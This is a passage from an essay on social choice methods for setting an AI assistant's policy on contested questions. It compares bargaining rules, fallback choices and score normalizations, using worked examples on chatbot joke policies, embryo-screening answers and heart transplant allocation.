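A model can reach a similar result without anyone intending it. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies generative models that developers retrain repeatedly on outputs selected by people with different preferences. When the groups' favorite outputs are far apart, the model ends up producing each group's favorites in proportion to that group's weight. Maximizing the weighted product gives the same proportions.

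### Giving everyone the same share

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another rule in 1975. It finds the most each person could gain without leaving anyone else below the fallback, then gives everyone the same percentage of their own maximum, making that percentage as high as possible. In the first row of the table, Ann could gain at most 9 and Bob at most 4. A lottery with a 43 percent chance of X gives each of them 68 percent of their maximum on average.

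If the fallback is everyone's worst option, these shares are the scores from range normalization. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule maximizes the lowest score, while range normalization maximizes the total. Their rule also depends on each person's best option, so it doesn't satisfy contraction consistency.

Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, better opportunities for the group can't hurt someone in the way they can under the rule that maximizes the product of gains. Suppose the possible gains for Ann and Bob are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7.5, 7.5), and both rules pick the last. Then (10, 7) becomes available. Whatever Ann gets, Bob can now get at least as much as before, but the product rule picks the new option and his gain drops to 7. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule uses a lottery to give each of them an expected gain of about 7.7.

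Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule also has odd results. Suppose Ann's and Bob's towns are dividing 20 days of an engineer's time, and Bob's town can use at most 10. Maximizing the product of the towns' gains gives each town 10 days. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives Ann's town 13.3 and Bob's 6.7, because Ann's could have used all 20. One reply is that the example uses the wrong fallback. If each town already has a right to 10 days, the fallback is 10 each, and both rules leave it there. But then the division depends on what each town was entitled to before the bargaining began.

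### What the fallback decides

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several fallbacks for moral theories: the worst available outcome for each theory, a lottery that selects each theory's preferred option with a probability equal to the credence in that theory, and an option fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. They don't find any of these compelling. Theories don't literally bargain, so there is no fact about what would happen if the talks broke down. Residents don't bargain either when a computer combines their preferences, so the same problem arises.

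The choice matters a great deal for the city. Each supporter again scores allowing any jokes at 6, allowing only gentle jokes at 5 and a ban at 2. Each objector scores the same policies at 20, 70 and 80. The city must pick one policy. We multiply all 100 residents' gains over the fallback and rule out any policy that leaves someone worse off than the fallback.

| Fallback | Worth to a supporter | Worth to an objector | Winner |
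|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's current ban on jokes | 2 | 80 | Ban |
| A chatbot that already writes any jokes | 6 | 20 | Any jokes |
| A resident drawn at random decides | 4.8 | 38 | Gentle jokes |
| Each person's worst policy on the list | 2 | 20 | Gentle jokes |
| The same, after someone lists mocking believers (2 and −430) | 2 | −430 | Any jokes |
| No chatbot, which everyone would miss | 0 | 0 | Gentle jokes |
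| No chatbot, but supporters have another one | 4 | 0 | Any jokes |
| No chatbot, which objectors would hardly miss | 0 | 69 | Ban |

Everyone's opinions of the three policies are the same in every row. In the first two rows, the status quo is already one group's favorite, so any change would make that group worse off and the rule keeps it. Whoever chose the chatbot's original settings has therefore in effect chosen the policy.

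In the row with mockery, a policy nobody wants changes the winner, as it did under variance normalization. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing each side's worst outcome only from the Pareto frontier. That excludes mockery, because a ban is just as good for supporters and much better for objectors.

In the last two rows, the group that does better without an agreement gets its favorite policy. Objectors who need the chatbot as much as anyone could therefore win a ban by pretending they don't. A very small group can also win. Suppose 99 residents gain 201 each from one policy and 200 from another, while one resident gains 1 from the first and 2 from the second. The second policy has the larger product of gains, because it reduces the 99 residents' gains by about half a percent and doubles the other resident's.

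Threats have the same effect. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing $100, and Ann can destroy $500 worth of Bob's property, without losing anything herself, if they fail to agree. Bob's fallback is $500 lower, so even a deal that gives him none of the money counts as a gain of $500 for him. Maximizing the product of their gains gives Ann the whole $100, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives her about $86. Animals, which can do little to harm people, would get very little from a bargain that took such power into account.

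We could rule out threats by setting the fallback at what each person can secure alone, whatever others do, or at an equal division of what is at stake. Both fallbacks work for money or engineers' time, but it is much less clear what a resident could secure alone in a dispute about what a chatbot says to everybody.

Developers can also use their own model as the fallback. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's moral judgments to a particular country by prompting it to answer as people from three age groups in that country and as the country as a whole. Part of their method, which they describe as inspired by bargaining, looks for an answer closer to each group's view than the fallback, which is the model's unprompted answer. It adds up the improvements instead of multiplying them, and counts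 losses more heavily than gains.

The method brought six of seven models 10 to 24 percent closer to human judgments across 20 countries, and the seventh 3 percent closer. Most of the improvement came from the prompted groups and from pooling decisions about the same country, so it is weak evidence for the bargaining step. That step protects any group that already agrees with the model, because such a group can only lose from bargaining. Dao-Sy and colleagues note that language models' answers are usually closest to those of people in rich Western countries.

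### Bargaining for all of humanity

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* argues that a lottery over everyone's favorite outcome would be a dangerous fallback in a very powerful AI system, even though it looks like the most neutral one. The post criticizes a version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal for an AI that does what humanity would want if people knew and understood more. In that version, delegates for every person bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, as in Newberry and Ord's moral parliament.

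Suppose one person in 1,000 wants the AI to punish everyone else as severely as possible, and each of the others would lose 10,000 units if it did. A 1-in-1,000 chance of that is an average loss of 10 units each, so they would agree to a milder punishment in which each loses 5. If the severe punishment were ten times worse, they would accept a loss of almost 100, so someone who wants to do more harm gets more. This problem hardly arises in the parliament's original use, which was to combine moral theories, because a theory rarely favors an outcome for being bad by another theory's standards.

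One commenter replied that the threat may fail if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone, because the milder punishment could then be nearly as bad as the worst one. The post's author answered that a capable AI could always devise something far worse than the milder punishment, and that a hateful person could ask for extra resources instead.

The obvious repairs also have problems. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers allowing only actions that make nobody worse off, but objects that no such actions exist when there are billions of people. The Nash product has the same problem, because one resident who prefers the fallback to everything else can block every alternative. Dropping the lottery would let a united 51 percent do whatever they liked to the other 49 percent, even if the majority hardly cared about it.

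The earlier post suggests ignoring any preference about a person unless it shows concern for that person's well-being or that person approves of the AI considering it. In the city, this could remove much of the dispute, because the objectors' wish to keep other residents from reading religious jokes might no longer count. The objectors could still ask not to see such jokes.

### Better deals that the product misses

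The product can also give poor results when we apply it to one decision at a time. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, someone with equal credence in two theories must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or spend it on reducing the risk of human extinction.

| | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
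| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If we take the two choices separately, with each theory's worse option as its fallback, maximizing the product leads to a coin flip for each, and the average result is 0 on both theories. If we take them together, it leads to the second row, which scores 9 on both because each theory's preferred option is chosen where the stakes are higher under that theory. A city would therefore have to bargain over all its chatbot policies at once, and somebody would have to decide which ones to include. Adding up scores on a fixed scale avoids this problem when the choices are independent.

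Another objection is that the product depends only on average gains, so a chatbot that writes religious jokes for 70 percent of requests scores the same as a single draw with a 70 percent chance of allowing them forever. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split a donation between two causes would be just as happy to toss a coin to decide which cause gets all of it. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximizing expected choice-worthiness, though bargaining's greater resistance to fanaticism might count in its favor.

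Ignoring the size of people's gains can also be wasteful when those gains are comparable. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives an example in which two people divide tokens that one of them can exchange for more money than the other. Suppose there are 100 tokens, worth $1 each to Ann and $10 each to Bob. Both bargaining rules give each person 50 tokens, so Ann gets $50 and Bob gets $500. If Bob took all the tokens and paid Ann $300, she would have $300 and he would have $700. People who support or object to a chatbot's jokes have no obvious way to make such payments to each other.

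### What people call a good compromise

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people find sums or products more convincing. They asked adults in the United States to imagine a health department choosing among three proposals that affected three equally large groups, and to pick the "best compromise". Each proposal would, for example, cut the cost of a medical visit by a certain number of dollars for each group. In the main set of scenarios, every number was 1, 51 or 101.

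When the rules disagreed, 54 percent of answers matched the product and 17 percent matched the sum. With charts, 67 to 76 percent matched the product and 11 to 18 percent matched the sum. The product's share was highest with a chart whose areas represented the sum, so the charts probably didn't create the preference for the product. The charts did help people understand the task. In scenarios where both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42 percent of answers matched it without charts, not far above the 33 percent expected from guessing.

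These results cover less ground than the number of scenarios suggests, because with only 1, 51 and 101 available, the rules can strictly disagree about just one kind of choice, which is whether to give two groups 101 and the third 1 or give all three 51. The first option has the larger sum, 203 to 153, and the second has the larger product. Two of the three groups would vote for the first, so participants who chose the second put fairness ahead of popularity among the groups. A rule that put the worst-off group first would also choose the second. Moore and colleagues report the same trend with numbers drawn from the whole range between 1 and 101, and say that participants also preferred the product rule's choice when it differed from the worst-off rule's.

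A 2023 version of GPT-4 favored the product even more strongly than people did. But in the main scenarios, when both rules recommended the same proposal, it picked that proposal significantly more often than chance only when the prompt explained how to calculate the product. Something other than fairness may therefore explain its choices.

The product was popular with outside observers, which doesn't prove that it is fair, though it might make a policy easier to accept. The experiment also avoided the problem of units, because a dollar off a medical visit was a dollar for every group, and it measured every group's gains from zero. If two of the groups could already get a $50 reduction without any agreement, their gains from the even proposal would shrink to $1 each. The product would then be higher if those two groups got $101 each and the third got $1, and participants who had chosen the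 even split out of fairness might well disagree with that outcome.

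## One contested moral question under each rule

Suppose people going through IVF ask an AI assistant about screening their embryos for traits that have nothing to do with disease, such as height. Its developers can choose among four kinds of answer:

- *Refuse*: The assistant won't discuss the subject.
- *Caution*: It explains the screening, but starts with the ethical objections and advises against it.
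- *Neutral*: It explains what the tests measure and how reliable they are, and gives no advice.
- *Help*: It also helps the user choose an embryo.

In this invented case, the developers ask 100 people to score the four answers, and the people fall into three groups.

| | Refuse | Caution | Neutral | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 opponents | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 44 supporters | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
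| 24 neutrals | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.45 |

The opponents think this kind of screening is wrong. They consider Refuse nearly as good as Caution, and Neutral nearly as bad as Help. The supporters think the parents should decide. The neutrals want the facts and dislike being steered either way.

### Three rules, three winners

Everyone's scores already run from 0 to 1, so range normalization doesn't change them. Variance normalization divides each person's scores by their standard deviation, and the Borda count replaces them with 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The table gives the averages per person, which we can compare only within a row.

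| | Refuse | Caution | Neutral | Help | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.288 | 0.592 | 0.536 | 0.548 | Caution |
| Variance | −0.639 | 0.189 | 0.202 | 0.248 | Help |
| Borda | 0.64 | 1.64 | 1.92 | 1.80 | Neutral |

Range normalization favors Caution because the opponents put it at the top of their scale and Help at the bottom. Choosing Caution over Help raises the opponents' scores by 1 point each, or 32 in total. It lowers the supporters' scores by 0.6 each and the neutrals' scores by 0.05 each, or 27.6 in total. Caution therefore wins, although 68 of the 100 people prefer Help.

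Variance normalization reduces the opponents' influence because their scores are all close to 0 or 1. Their standard deviation is 0.45, while the other two groups' is about 0.36. Dividing scores by the standard deviation makes a supporter's gap count for about 26 percent more than an opponent's gap of the same size, and a neutral's for 27 percent more. The 27.6 points that supporters and neutrals lose under Caution now equal 34.7 of the opponents' points. The opponents gain only 32, so Help moves ahead.

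The Borda count favors Neutral because it uses only the order in which people rank the answers. Everyone ranks Neutral and Help next to each other, so the one that more people prefer scores higher, and Neutral wins by 56 to 44. The opponents supply 32 of those 56 votes, even though they see almost no difference between the two answers.

Two other methods each select the same answer as one of these rules. A reward model would rank Neutral first if people always chose the answer they prefer and every pair came up equally often, because its ranking would then follow the Borda count. Multiplying together each person's gain over their worst answer would select Caution.

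The scores in this example are deliberately close. If 15 of the supporters became opponents, all three rules would pick Caution. The choice of rule matters when opinion is divided and the groups' scores follow different patterns, which is likely for the moral questions people argue about most.

### Removing an answer that can't win

Everyone ranks Refuse below Caution, so the developers might reasonably delete it from the list before they normalize the scores.

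| | Caution | Neutral | Help | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.32 | 0.419 | 0.46 | Help |
| Variance | −0.211 | 0.031 | 0.180 | Help |
| Borda | 0.64 | 1.24 | 1.12 | Neutral |

Under range normalization, removing Refuse drops Caution from first place to last, though nobody has changed their mind about the remaining answers. Supporters and neutrals rated Refuse worst, so it scored zero on their scales. Without it, Caution becomes their worst answer, and the gap between Caution and their favorite grows from 0.6 points to 1. The opponents' scale still runs from Help to Caution, so their numbers stay the same while everyone else's gaps grow by two-thirds.

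This deletion does not change the winner under the other two rules. But with other lists, adding or removing an option can change the winner under either rule, as happened with variance voting when researchers added a doomsday option to the trolley problem.

Either list is defensible. Refuse can't win, so it seems irrelevant to the choice among the other answers. But the supporters' dislike of Refuse shows that Caution is far from the worst outcome for them, and the shorter list discards that information. A developer who wanted the assistant to help with screening could justify the shorter list as tidier without mentioning the result.

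If we restore all four answers, adding up the scores can also produce any of the three winners, depending on the unit we use for one group.

| Group whose scores we double | Caution | Neutral | Help | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2 | 53.6 | 54.8 | Caution |
| 32 opponents | 91.2 | 56.8 | 54.8 | Caution |
| 44 supporters | 76.8 | 80.0 | 98.8 | Help |
| 24 neutrals | 68.8 | 77.6 | 65.6 | Neutral |

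Doubling a group's scores doesn't change its preferences, but even a smaller increase can change which option wins. Raising the supporters' scores by 17 percent is enough for Help to win, and raising the neutrals' scores by 39 percent is enough for Neutral to win. We can't reliably tell whether one group cares 17 percent more than another, either by asking people how strongly they care or by inferring it from their behavior.

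### Two scales in a study of heart transplants

The same choice arises in work on real medical decisions. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people from academic communities what the US system for allocating donor hearts should achieve. Participants compared outcomes for the whole system, not for individual patients. In one comparison, a donated heart added 9.7 years of life on average under option A and 10.4 under option B. Option B also improved survival on the waiting list, but it gave transplants to fewer patients from disadvantaged communities.

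After about 40 comparisons per person, an algorithm estimated the weight each participant gave to six objectives, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, years of life gained got 0.37 and survival on the waiting list 0.28. The overall transplant rate got 0.12, the transplant rates for biologically and socio-economically disadvantaged patients got 0.10 and 0.09 respectively, and the distance hearts travel got 0.04.

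A person's answers determine only the ratios between their weights, so researchers have to fix the overall size. Zilberstein and colleagues average weights that add up to 1 in the main text and weights of unit length, whose squares add up to 1, in an appendix, where they note that everyone's weights need a common normalization. For a single person, the two versions represent the same preferences, but averaging them across people can give different results.

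An example with made-up numbers shows how this can matter. Suppose there are only two objectives. Ann cares only about the first, and Bob cares equally about both. One change to the allocation policy would gain 1 unit on the first objective, and another would gain 2.7 units on the second.

| | Ann's weights | Bob's weights | Average | Ratio | Value of 1 unit on the first | Value of 2.7 units on the second |
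|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Weights have unit length | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.85, 0.35 | 2.41 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The first change wins if the weights add up to 1, and the second wins if they have unit length. Unit length gives Bob more influence because he spreads his concern across several objectives. Under that rule, someone who cares equally about six objectives has a total weight of 2.45, while someone who cares about only one has a total of 1.

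These two scales are closely related to range and variance normalization. If every objective can take any value from 0 to 1, a person's weights add up to the difference between their scores for the best and worst possible outcomes, so making the weights sum to 1 gives everyone the same range. If the objectives vary independently and by the same amount, scaling the weights to unit length gives everyone the same variance.

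The study's main result probably doesn't depend on the scale. Zilberstein and colleagues used the average weights to design a new allocation policy and tested it on historical data. It did better than the current US policy on five of the six objectives and worse only on distance, so it would score higher under nearly any set of weights. Under the average weights, it achieved 95 percent of the best result possible in hindsight, compared with 66 percent for the current policy.

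A closer comparison is with a policy that always picks the patient who would gain the most years of life, which scored 92 percent. It gained slightly more years of life per heart than the new policy (10.21 versus 10.10), but fewer patients from disadvantaged communities got a transplant (60.8 versus 66.2 percent). The ranking of these two policies depends on how much people's concern for equity counts relative to their concern for years of life.

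Averages also don't show how unevenly people care. The weight on biologically disadvantaged patients, who are harder to match with a donor, averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16. Since no weight can be negative, these figures mean that at least one participant gave this objective about a third or more of their total weight.

### Whether strong conviction should count for more

Political scientists have long debated what a democracy owes to people who care much more than the majority. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl thought that someone who accepts majority rule when both sides care equally might find it intolerable when a bare majority slightly prefers one option and a large minority strongly prefers another. He wrote that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation". Kendall and Carey's *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory* (1968)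 quotes this passage and one from Henry Mayo, who conceded that letting a lukewarm majority overrule a passionate minority of nearly the same size would defy common sense and fair play, but called the case artificial. Kendall and Carey complain that Dahl appealed only to stability and gave no ethical justification, and that Mayo said only that such cases wouldn't arise, except perhaps with alienated or permanent minorities.

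Kendall and Carey begin with two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four people have mild preferences, while Mr. Smith is exhausted and desperately wants to stay in and chat. Letting him have his way seems fair and sensible, but Kendall and Carey reject the general principle that a preference should win just because it is intense. They think the most a political system can do is help each side anticipate correctly how the other will react.

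The embryo case is a version of Dahl's problem. When range normalization puts Caution ahead of Help, 32 people who care a great deal defeat 68, of whom 24 hardly care. Someone who thinks Mr. Smith should get his way may welcome this result. But Mr. Smith's preference is about his own evening, whereas most of the opponents will never ask the assistant about embryos themselves and are objecting to what other people do.

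*Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making* (1988) separates wants from judgments for this reason. It asks whether the strength of a judgment or belief should influence a decision in the way that the strength of a want should. How strongly opponents feel that choosing embryos by height is wrong has no bearing on whether they are right. Some may object only because they believe the tests don't work. Good evidence that the tests do work would presumably change their scores, so the developers should look into the tests before giving that objection extra weight.

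One response is to count only what people stand to gain or lose themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these welfare preferences, and distinguish them from judgments about what is best all things considered. Suppose eight of the opponents have a disability and fear that screening will lead others to value them less, while the other 24 simply think it is wrong. If we drop those 24, Help beats Caution by 54.8 to 35.2. But this treats the two sides unequally, because most supporters aren't having IVF either, and their belief that parents should be free to choose is also a moral judgment. If we dropped every such judgment, only a few people on either side would be left.

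The stability argument is weaker for an AI assistant than for a state, because people who dislike an assistant's answers can usually switch to another one. Dahl blamed the American Civil War on intense preferences about western lands, as Hill (2022) recalls in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action*. The war also shows the danger of rewarding intensity for its own sake. The dispute over those lands was about slavery, and a rule that gave extra weight to strong feelings would have helped slaveholders, while the people they enslaved had no vote.

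Hill gives a more favorable account of intensity in a model of an election with three voters. Two voters prefer one policy and the third prefers the other. Getting the preferred policy is worth 1 to a voter with a mild preference and more than 2 to a voter with an intense one, so one intense voter can outweigh two mild ones. The candidates know which policy each voter wants, but not how strongly. Voters can show that they care by doing something that takes effort or money, such as volunteering or donating, and candidates sometimes respond by adopting the minority's policy. If the minority cares enough, total welfare rises, although the majority loses.

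Hill defines intensity as how much voters care about a policy relative to other political considerations. To compare voters, the model assumes that the other influences on their votes are random and equally large for everyone. This gives a common unit, as equal noise does in the Bradley-Terry model. If other considerations matter very little to the minority voter, the model's estimate will wrongly show strong concern about the policy.

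According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of student notes on the book, Dahl concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule can solve the intensity problem. He thought American democracy survived because shared values had ruled out most alternatives before any vote, so losing was usually tolerable. An assistant's developers can't count on such agreement, since they write the list of answers themselves and many of their users live in different societies.

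### Values that people refuse to trade

Every rule that uses strength of preference assumes people can say how much of one thing they would give up for another. Some people refuse to do this for their deepest values. Suppose one opponent ranks the answers in the same order as the other opponents (Caution, Refuse, Neutral, Help) but thinks helping someone select an embryo is so wrong that no chance of it is acceptable.

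We can try to score this person's preferences with lotteries. Caution, their best answer, scores 1, and Help, their worst, scores 0. Neutral's score is the chance of Caution, with Help otherwise, that they would find as good as getting Neutral for certain. They reject every lottery with any chance of Help, so we can only give Neutral a 1. Refuse gets a 1 for the same reason. The scores therefore don't show that the person strongly dislikes Neutral.

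Seven such people among the 32 opponents are enough to change the result. Under range normalization, Neutral's total rises from 53.6 to 59.9, just above Caution's 59.2. Because these seven object absolutely to Help, the assistant gives the Neutral answer, which all 32 opponents like much less than Caution.

If the developers instead treated such an objection as infinitely strong, a single person could overrule everyone else, which is the most extreme form of the fanaticism problem. If one of the supporters felt just as absolutely about parents' freedom to choose, adding the two infinite claims would give no answer. A veto has the same difficulty, because the developers have to decide whose objections qualify. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a veto for copyright holders, so that a majority who would enjoy AI-written copies of their stories can't outvote them. That veto protects the holders'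 own work, whereas the opponents would be claiming a say over other people's embryos.

Other people are willing to compare their values but can't reach a verdict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a secure country without political freedom. Someone may prefer neither country without finding them equally good. A utility function can't represent this judgment because it assigns each country a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

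*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) examines what happens when researchers force people with several priorities to choose between two options. In its model, each priority has its own ranking of the options and its own authority. In one example, a person must choose whether a runaway trolley hits their mother or 1,000 strangers. In another, the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. A person might choose either option in both cases, even though they are torn over the first choice and indifferent to the second.

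This difference matters a great deal for measuring strength of preference. If a person chooses each option half the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives both options the same score, whether the person is torn or indifferent. Someone who agonizes over whether the assistant should help would therefore count as not caring. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that letting people report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. The transplant study let participants say that two outcomes were "too close to call", but treated this answer as meaning the outcomes were about equally good.

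Flanigan and Si also point out that some priorities apply to a whole policy rather than to single cases. For example, someone might think an assistant should treat questions about embryos the same way as questions about choosing a tall sperm donor, so the answer they prefer to the first depends on how the assistant answers the second. Flanigan and Si prove that comparing individual cases can't detect some of these priorities, even if researchers suspect they exist.

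If people are unsure of their scores, the developers can use a range instead of a single number, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest for incomplete preferences. Suppose the 24 neutrals can say only that Help is worth between 0.3 and 0.6 to them. Help's total is then between 51.2 and 58.4, and Caution wins under range normalization at every total in that interval. Using a range doesn't help with the seven absolute opponents, who are sure of their view.

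Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have the people affected negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays than settle such questions by adding up preferences. They also think a good assistant leaves hard personal choices to the user and helps them make an informed decision, which sounds most like Neutral. But the opponents may reply that the decision isn't purely personal, and negotiators would have to deal with that disagreement too.

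### What developers would have to disclose

If developers wrote only that they had asked 100 people and adopted the best-supported answer, that description could be true of Caution, Neutral or Help. Halpern and colleagues argue that social choice theory can make the moral assumptions in such methods explicit, so that others can compare them. To do this for the embryo question, the developers would have to publish their scaling rule, their reason for choosing it and the full list of answers they used, including any they later deleted.

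In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) propose a minimum standard for research on systems meant to reflect diverse views. Researchers should state what the system is supposed to achieve, whose preferences define success, how they sampled those people, and how they collected judgments and candidate answers. They should also explain how they measured the model's responses and which metric tests their claim. Following this standard would tell us who the 100 people were and where the four answers came from, but we might still have to guess about the scale.

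Wu and Bodhwani separately ask researchers to state explicitly how they combine views, and to distinguish describing public opinion from acting on it. If a user asks what people think about embryo screening, the assistant can report that 32 percent favor Caution, 44 percent Help and 24 percent Neutral, without putting their views on a common scale. The assistant needs that scale only when it has to choose one way of answering.

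They also warn that the result can depend on how researchers divide people into groups. Suppose the developers want every viewpoint to count equally, however many people hold it. With three viewpoints, Caution wins with an average of 0.60, against 0.57 for Neutral and 0.48 for Help. If the developers then count religious and secular neutrals as separate viewpoints, though both give the same scores, Neutral wins with 0.68 and Caution falls to 0.55. A reader would notice this only if they knew how the developers had defined the viewpoints.

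It would help if the developers published how easily the result could change. Under range normalization, Help would overtake Caution if three of the opponents became supporters. A random sample of 100 people can easily be off by that much, so the developers shouldn't present Caution as the public's clear choice even if everyone accepts their scaling rule. They should also report each group's score, because Caution's average of 0.592 doesn't show that it scores 1 with the opponents and only 0.4 with everyone else.

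Developers who see the scores before they choose a rule can pick the answer they like and then justify the rule that selects it. They could prevent this by fixing the rule and the list of answers in advance. But if they announce the rule before people give their scores, some people will exaggerate to take advantage of it. To avoid this, the developers could deposit the rule with an independent body before the survey and publish it afterward. This works best for a single survey, since people who expect the developers to use the same rule again can adjust their scores the next time.
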